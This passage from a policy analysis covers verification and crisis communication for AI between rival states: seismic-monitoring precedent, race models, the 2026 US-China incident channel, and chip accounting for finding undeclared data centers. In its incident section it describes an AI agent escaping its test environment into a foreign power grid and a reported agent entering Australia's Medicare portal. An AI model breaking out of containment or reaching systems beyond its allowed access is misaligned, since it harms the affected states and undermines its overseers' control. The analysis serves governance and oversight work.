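Scientists from rival states have also developed monitoring methods long before their governments were ready to sign a treaty. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from Western, Soviet-bloc and nonaligned countries. Their governments disagreed about whether to ban nuclear tests and whether anyone could verify a ban, but the Group only had to work out how countries could pool seismic records to detect and locate underground explosions.

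It tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, more than 30 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a tremor reached each station and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings as well, and experimental centers in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra analyzed them. In the third trial, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a single international center. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and drew heavily on this design for the treaty's seismic network.

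In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

The test ban treaty has still not entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Good monitoring removed one reason to refuse but could not make governments want the treaty. The Group's task was also easier in one respect than checking AI would be. A seismometer can detect an explosion from another continent, and it records earthquakes the rest of the time, so hosting one gives away few secrets, whereas some checks on AI would have to take place inside a rival's data centers.

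Rivals could first test such checks on computers that hold no secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could serve as a proof of concept. But the trials would have to move much faster than the Group did to be ready for an agreement in 2029, the date given in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

### When knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

Information can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows when, using a model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures hostility. A disaster is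 worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what they know. The following formulas apply up to the maximum of 1.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the level is μ/(2*e*).
- If each knows only its own capability, *c*, it is *c*/(1 + *e*).
- If both know both capabilities, it is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the winner's head start.

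These formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In these cases, most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capabilities. Real developers already know roughly what their models can do, and no institution can change that. The practical question is therefore whether they should also learn about their rivals' capabilities. The last two columns show that this can raise the risk, lower it or make no difference.

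The effect depends on what they learn. In the first row, a leader with a capability of 0.9 that doesn't know its rival's chooses a safety level of 0.45, which leaves a 55% chance of disaster. If it learns that the rival is at 0.8, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.1, it can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%.

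Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the same question but give chance a role in deciding the winner. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Revealing capabilities again makes a race more dangerous if rivals discover that they are close, and safer if they discover a wide gap. The second effect is usually larger, so a race is usually safer if rivals know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

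This is encouraging for institutionalists, but "usually" describes an average over many possible races. If the United States and China are nearly level, hostile and convinced that a small lead is decisive, a precise and trusted comparison could make both less careful.

### What rivals can safely tell each other

Both models are about information on who is ahead. Their teams already understand the danger and cannot see how careful their rivals are. The models therefore give no reason to hide evidence that AI is dangerous or that a rival is taking the precautions it promised. Rivals can share both kinds of evidence, along with the definitions and test methods needed to interpret it. They should withhold AI model weights, techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and detailed tests of a model's ability to help build weapons.

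It is often hard to share evidence of danger without also revealing who is ahead. If an institute publishes a test in which a new model broke into a well-defended network, it warns other governments and shows them how far the developer has progressed. Accident reports and inspectors' data can also reveal a developer's progress. The UN Panel's preliminary report itself put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%.

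Institutes can reduce this problem by reporting less detail. They could publish how often safeguards failed across several unnamed models, or say whether a model crossed an agreed danger threshold without giving its exact score. Inspectors could report whether a party complied without estimating how close it was to winning.

Rivals would have to decide whether to publish comparisons before they knew the result. If they published only when the gap was wide, they would soon take silence to mean that the race was close. Regular comparisons are worth the risk if a wide gap is likely, but rivals that are probably close should not publish them. Even without published comparisons, rivals can roughly judge the gap from the scores that companies advertise and from government spying, so an institution can only avoid making that judgment more precise.

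## Incident warnings and crisis communication

Some information is useful only if it arrives within hours, whereas rivals can take months over a scientific assessment. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its computers, for example, needs to know at once whether anyone ordered the intrusion. A prompt warning from the agent's home country could help answer that, and would reveal much less than a detailed test result. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, but they have not said publicly how it would work.

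### How a stray agent could start a crisis

Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent that gets out of its test environment and into the control system of a power grid in state B. The incident could turn into a conflict in five steps:

1. The agent crosses the border. The company may not have noticed, and A's government probably knows nothing.
2. B detects an intrusion from A's territory but cannot tell whether a military unit, a criminal or a runaway agent is behind it.
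3. B assumes that A's government ordered the intrusion. If B wrongly assumed an accident, it might be unprepared for a real attack, so suspicion looks like the safer mistake.
4. B responds, perhaps by hacking the computers that the intrusion came from and putting its forces on alert.
5. A, which still doesn't know about the agent, sees an unprovoked attack and responds in turn.

A warning helps most before step 3, when B is still looking for an explanation and can use technical details to shut the agent out. Once B has decided that the intrusion was deliberate, the same message sounds like an excuse. By step 5 a technical notice is of little use, and the leaders have to talk to each other.

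Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe the danger that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI can already speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. These dangers are a reason to send warnings quickly, but also to limit their number so that they don't add to the overload.

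No publicly known AI incident between the two countries has gone beyond step 2. In one case, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Chinese officials who found their data at an American company might reasonably have suspected theft, but Bessent thinks the incident helped convince them of how powerful the technology is.

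### The US-China agreement of September 2026

The two governments began with a narrower aim. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The plan then was a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026), a goal both governments could share without much mutual trust.

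In September, American and Chinese security experts proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, along with limits on AI in nuclear systems and human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. On September 20, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue and said they were part of their regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

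After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but refers to AI instead of SI throughout. It also puts the next exchange "in" November 2026, while the American text has "by" November.

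"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, whereas researchers use the term for AI that far exceeds human ability. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to adopt the new term, but China's published text does not use it. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean all AI. It could matter if an official later argued that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent was not an SI incident because the agent was not "super intelligence".

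More importantly, the governments did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with a military AI system might belong in either channel, so each side could expect to hear about it through a different one.

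China and the United States also seem to want different things from the dialogue. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Neither position rules out a warning channel, which doesn't require either country to limit its AI.

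### Whether the channel has operated

In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) made it sound as if the channel was taking shape. The report is based on Bessent's November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Treasury published the speech, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) covers it more fully. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and establish a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents. The testing exchange was new, but the channel was the same one from September.

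Bessent was also describing American expectations. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that China's public summary did not list these areas of work. EconoTimes also found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

No public report shows that the channel has opened or carried a warning. On October 3, a week after the agreement, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process. Bessent gave no start date in the November speech. On November 18, Al-Sayed wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that Trump and Xi might discuss establishing the channel at that week's summit in Shenzhen. After the summit, the leaders spoke of guardrails and human control, but neither government announced that the channel was working. The two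 governments may have tested it privately, and they can always send warnings through their embassies.

### What four older arrangements specified

The rules for a warning system must specify what triggers a warning, who sends and receives it, how soon, what it must contain, who else may see it, and what happens next. Four earlier arrangements varied widely in how fully they specified these points.

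| | 1963 US-Soviet hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1986 nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "emergency", with no definition | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | A radioactive release that could matter for safety in another country | An event that meets at least two of four criteria |
| Contact point | A terminal in each capital | Naval attachés | Named national authorities and the International Atomic Energy Agency | National offices on call at all times, and the World Health Organization (WHO) |
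| Deadline | None | None for incidents; usually 3 to 5 days' notice of dangerous exercises | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify |
| Minimum content | None | "Appropriate information" | Time, place, nature, likely cause, details of the release | Source, test results, cases, deaths |
| Confidentiality | Private line | Mostly private, by practice | The sender may mark information as confidential | WHO may share it in defined cases |
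| Follow-up | None | Yearly meeting of the navies | Updates and answers to questions | Updates, and a reply to WHO queries within 24 hours |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when urgent messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. It carried text, not speech, and neither side had to use it. It still proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union therefore learned the reason for the alarming flights while they were still under way.

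The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated how the US and Soviet navies behaved as well as how they communicated. Their ships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and not to aim weapons at them in mock attacks, and officers from both navies reviewed incidents every year. Dangerous encounters became much rarer. The agreement could not settle disputes about the law of the sea, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two countries disagreed about the right to sail there.

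The 1986 convention was a response to Chernobyl. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident until more than two days after the explosion, by which time a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention specifies in detail what a state must report, but it provides no good way to deal with a state that denies having anything to report. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were the source, and no country has ever notified the others of an accident that caused the release.

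The International Health Regulations are the most precise of the four, but precision may not be enough. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The regulations require countries to justify such restrictions, but WHO cannot enforce this. A government that saw what happened to South Africa would hesitate to report as quickly.

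With AI, a government might fear that other countries would ban its companies' models or use the report to justify export controls.

Calls between the United States and China have sometimes gone unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defense secretary's request to speak to the Chinese defense minister. The two countries had the equipment for a call, but China treated the conversation as a political favor it could refuse.

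### What an AI channel would need

Christopher LaRoche argues, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when one should notify the other of an incident, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack. The older arrangements offer possible models for these criteria and for the rest of a working channel.

- **Trigger.** The health regulations' method of counting criteria would suit AI, because no single criterion works well alone. The two sides could ask whether a system has reached computers in the other country, whether its developer has lost control of it, whether it has touched government, military or other critical systems, and whether the other side could mistake it for an attack. Two yeses would require a warning.
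- **Contact point.** Each side needs an office that is open day and night, with technical staff who can reach the country's leaders. The nuclear risk reduction centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 are one model. Al-Sayed thinks Trump and Xi could follow it if they avoid its limitations. Duty officers should have to acknowledge every message, even when their leaders are not on speaking terms.
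- **Deadline.** A government could send a first notice within an hour of learning about an incident and a fuller report within three days. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed 72 hours would be adequate for the report but far too slow for the notice. Developers need a deadline for telling their own government as well.
- **Minimum content.** The first notice should identify the system's operator, describe what it has done and whether it is still running, and include technical details that help the other side find and block it. It does not need model weights or test scores.
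- **Confidentiality.** The recipient should be free to use a warning to protect its own systems and warn others in danger, but not to publish it for political advantage.
- **Follow-up.** The sender should preserve its records and answer questions, and officials from both sides should review past incidents once a year, as the navies did. They should also test the line. American and Soviet operators did this with the hotline every hour.

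Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which could help governments agree on what should trigger a warning. Two governments that test agents in similar ways are more likely to agree on when a developer has lost control of one. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

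### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

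Preventing this delay would have required a rule that made OpenAI report promptly. A channel between governments would not have prevented it, because the two allies already have many ways to reach each other and a government can only pass on what it knows. If OpenAI had been required to tell Washington within a day, and Washington to tell Canberra within an hour, Australia would have known about a day after OpenAI did. These deadlines would have started only when OpenAI noticed the breach, so companies also need to monitor what their agents do outside company networks.

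The case also shows why the trigger should not depend on harm. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, and an American official could have decided in good faith that a breach of a health statistics portal did not qualify. The breach would clearly qualify under the four criteria above, because the agent reached a foreign government's computers and the victim could have mistaken this for an attack.

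### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

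According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. No public account mentions an advance warning to China.

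The four criteria would not have required a warning. No agent crossed a border, nobody lost control of a model, and nothing looked like an attack. At most one criterion applies, because the weaknesses concern critical systems. An incident channel can therefore miss an AI system's discovery of something that puts every country at risk, even though this is one of the most consequential things such a system can do.

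Extending the channel to such discoveries would be hard. If the United States named the vulnerable algorithms, China could repair its own systems, but it could also look for the same weaknesses to use against others. If the United States stays silent, China has to wonder whether the NSA is already reading its traffic. Chinese officials also cannot tell from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect China's own cryptographic standards.

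Software companies face this problem on a smaller scale. They usually tell the maker of a faulty product privately, then publish the details after an agreed time. Two governments could adapt this practice. A first message would state which broad type of cryptography is at risk, how urgent the danger is and what to switch to, but not how to exploit the weakness. The public statement already provides part of this information by endorsing the post-quantum standards. A realist would doubt that any government would give up an intelligence advantage so early, and is probably right when only one side knows about the weakness. But here two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer, perhaps a Chinese one, may soon find them too, which makes the secret less valuable and a warning easier to give.

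### Warnings that never come, or that nobody believes

A state may withhold a warning because it hopes nobody will find out. Suppose that reporting an incident does a state 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and restrictions, and that being caught hiding it does 10. The state will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 30%. If other countries respond to reports with bans that raise the harm from reporting to 8, that threshold rises to 80%. If they agree not to punish prompt reports, and this lowers the harm to 1, the threshold falls to 10%.

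Other countries can easily detect radioactive fallout, so a large nuclear accident rarely stays secret for long, but a victim may never notice an AI agent that enters a computer and leaves. States that want honest warnings should therefore improve their own ability to detect intrusions and be lenient toward those who report them. They should not be lenient toward companies that hide incidents, because that would also reduce the penalty for being caught.

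The victim may also disbelieve a warning it receives. Suppose B detects an intrusion from A and thinks there is an even chance that A ordered it. A warning should change B's mind more if A would usually send one after a real accident and would rarely send a false one after an attack.

| A warns after an accident | A warns after an attack | Chance of an attack if A warns | Chance of an attack if A is silent |
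|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 54% |

If an attacker would send the same message as an innocent state, B learns nothing from the warning. A warning becomes convincing when few attackers would want to send it, for example because it arrives before B has noticed the intrusion or because it helps B remove the agent.

A trusted channel also makes the absence of a warning more suspicious. In the third row, B should be 83% sure of an attack if no warning comes. But if A's companies hide their accidents, A's government won't warn B about most of them, and the last row applies instead. If B still relied on the third row, it would be far too suspicious. This is the greatest danger of opening a channel before developers have a duty to report accidents to their own governments.

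An attacker could use the channel to give a false explanation of its actions. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its president. Carter did not believe him, and the lie was no more useful over the hotline than it would have been in public.

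If state A warns state B that an AI agent from A has gone rogue, B will find the claim hard to disprove, so the warning should not release A from responsibility. A would still have to stop the agent, pay for the damage and show B the developer's records of the agent's instructions. The developer could also regularly deposit digital fingerprints of those records with a neutral party, so that later changes could be detected. A state that planned its cover story could still create false records from the start, or deliberately leave a dangerous agent poorly contained. After a third such "accident" in B's ministries, B would have good reason to treat the incidents as attacks, whatever the records showed.

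## Accounting for AI chips and finding undeclared data centers

Governments choose what to report through a warning channel, but an agreement to limit AI also needs evidence that rivals can check. Most proposals would get this evidence from compute. Each state would declare its AI chips and what it uses them for. Other states would check those uses, and would also want to know that the state has no large amount of undeclared compute, meaning chips or uses of chips it has not reported. The search for undeclared compute starts with counting chips.

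### Why proposals count chips

Building a leading AI model takes algorithms, data and compute. An algorithm can fit in an email, and no state can prove that nobody on its territory has a copy. Chips are easier to account for because each can be in only one place at a time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that accounting for chips would intrude less than accounting for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can deny others access to chips and can measure the work chips do. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

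In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that counting AI chips is better than counting data centers. When they wrote, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every data center would find no AI chips at most of them, and would sometimes find a government's classified networks. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so the total number of chips matters more than the size of any one data center.

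### The narrow points in the supply chain

Counting is feasible because very few firms can make the most advanced AI chips.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands) makes all commercial EUV machines |
| Fabrication | Plants turn silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all the advanced ones |
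| Memory | High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | Plants join processor and memory into one chip | Mainly TSMC |

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the last three steps, found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Inspectors would therefore do best to count at the packaging and memory plants, where most of the output goes into AI chips. Each model of chip needs a known amount of memory, so inspectors could also check the number of chips that makers report against memory sales.

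Lithography is the hardest step to copy. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) argues that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV production should start from the late 2030s. But Chinese companies, including Huawei, already make AI chips with older machines, and a count at TSMC would miss those chips. The United States and its partners could count most of the advanced chips that China buys from abroad, but they would need access to Chinese plants to count the chips China makes itself. China would need similar access to know how many chips American companies have.

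A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to settle where an EUV machine is, even though it is about the size of a bus. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration confronted ASML with concerns that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML strongly denied it, according to *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (TechNews, 2026), and *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes the rumor as an object of ridicule. Governments could settle a claim like this in days if they shared a register of all EUV machines and inspectors could visit them.

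### From the factory to the scrapyard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty with detailed rules for accounting for AI chips (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The rules would also suit a milder agreement. They apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit for comparing others. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

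1. Within 120 days, each state finds its clusters and submits a register to a joint technical body. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The state updates it at least every 90 days.
2. Monitors follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale until someone installs it at a declared site. A plant that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
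3. A state that plans to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
4. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. Otherwise, a state could write off chips and keep them.

Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest clusters. They expect authorities to find those with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. Most of the chips should therefore enter the register quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

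Chips that companies sold before anyone tracked them are the hardest to account for, so a register will be more accurate the earlier it starts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose requiring chipmakers to report how many chips they produce and where they send them, and checking the reports with regular and surprise audits. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed giving every chip a unique identifier and making sellers report each transfer.

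Inspectors can check a register of chips without seeing every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how they could pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. Suppose a site has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If only 100 are missing, the chance drops to 26%, so a sample of this size would probably miss a small diversion.

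Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within one millisecond would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometers from the server. Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years off when they wrote. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

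### When the count leaves a gap

Once a register exists, inspectors can compare the chips a state has received with the chips it can account for. The following example uses invented figures, in H100-equivalents.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the state, according to makers' records | 2,000,000 |
| Registered at declared sites | 1,750,000 |
| In transit or monitored storage | 60,000 |
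| Certified as destroyed | 90,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 |

The missing 100,000 chips could be in a secret data center. Running at half their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. A run of that size would reach even the loosest limit among the proposals discussed below. But there are innocent explanations. Companies may have scrapped chips before the agreement, resold them abroad or recorded a sale twice, and owners of very small clusters do not have to register. The delivery figure may also be wrong. If it is accurate to within 3%, the real gap is between 40,000 and 160,000.

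The gap therefore sets an upper limit on how much the state could be hiding, but it is weak evidence that the state is hiding anything. Which chips are missing and who bought them can matter more than how many are missing. Inspectors should worry much more if all the missing chips are recent models that went to one buyer than if they are old models that went to thousands of small buyers.

Even a perfect balance would not rule out a secret stock, because chips may have entered the country without appearing in the delivery records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A balance for China based on official deliveries would not include these chips, but the balances for the countries they passed through would have gaps that those countries might be unable to explain.

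Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with missing material in their accounts. In early 2003, Japan could not account for about 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, enough for about 25 bombs. Within months, officials recalculated the figure as 59 kilograms. Chips should be easier to account for because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

Public data already allow a rough accounting of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

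Finding out who owns a chip is much easier than finding out where it is. Epoch AI located facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A government that could demand sales records and question owners would locate many more chips, at least on its own territory.

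### Searching for sites that nobody declared

Satellites can search for undeclared data centers without permission from the state below. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site may cover only 2,000 square meters, but it is recognizable because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to identify because it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel.

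The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which an image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data center in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. The test is good evidence that data centers above 10 megawatts can be detected, but weak evidence that smaller ones can't be, because intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

Electricity records also work best for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. If analysts wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, inspectors would make about 50 needless visits among 1,000 large data centers, which is manageable, but about 1,000 among 20,000 smaller ones. The real error rate is unknown. Ansari found no published study that measures it, and points out that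 climate simulations and other heavy computing can draw power much as AI training does.

The usefulness of trade and financial records depends less on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues rate tracking chip sales as very useful to foreign inspectors at every scale from 16 to 100,000 H100s. Suppliers of the many other specialized components a data center needs also keep records. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could forge documents, but forgery is riskier when the people who handle the documents might reveal it.

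They consider people a more robust source of evidence than satellites, audits or inspections of suspect sites. By their count, developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including the workers who built and maintained the data centers.

In Gan's model of a paused race, inspectors needed only about a 32% chance of finding a breakout within a year to deter it. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, 77 people would be enough. A state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance per person might be far lower. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs, though people still have to build and maintain the data center.

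National intelligence services can look for undeclared sites without waiting for an agreement, by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and breaking into computers. Several Cold War treaties barred the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification. But other countries often cannot check intelligence, so a government that accuses its rival may have to choose between revealing its source and asking others to take its word.

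These methods work better together, because a state that tries to evade one usually has to spend more money or involve more people, which makes the others more likely to detect it.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a cheater would build a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught.

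Koopmanschap and Barten set out to find the weakest part. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- Inspectors must prevent chips under monitoring from being used for violations.
- They must ensure that all new chips come under monitoring.
- They must find existing chips that are outside it.

Checks inside known facilities address only the first of these.

They then compared eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. The proposals contain 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, 11 for new chips and only 8 for finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre include no measure for finding hidden capacity.

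Koopmanschap and Barten's main finding is that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity fails before other checks do. Inspectors can monitor known chips whether a violation takes a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and can cut their power as a last resort. They can also track new chips through a handful of plants. But a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings it could be mistaken for. Sites that aren't deliberately concealed remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, though Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

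These numbers are less certain than the order in which the parts fail. They are also based on the assumption that governments monitor known and new chips properly, and do not cover how the United States and China would confirm this about each other. But if monitoring of new chips works, the search becomes easier over time because a state cannot add to its hidden stock.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement bans. Four of the eight proposals set a limit on the compute used in a training run. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that limit if their chips ran at half of peak speed.

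| Banned training run | Proposed by | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 117 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A single site just too small for satellites to find reliably would need more than three years to exceed the loosest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, but little more than a day to exceed the strictest, 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could therefore rely heavily on satellites to enforce the loosest limit, but they would need chip records and information from people to enforce the strictest.

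### Why a fixed threshold wears out

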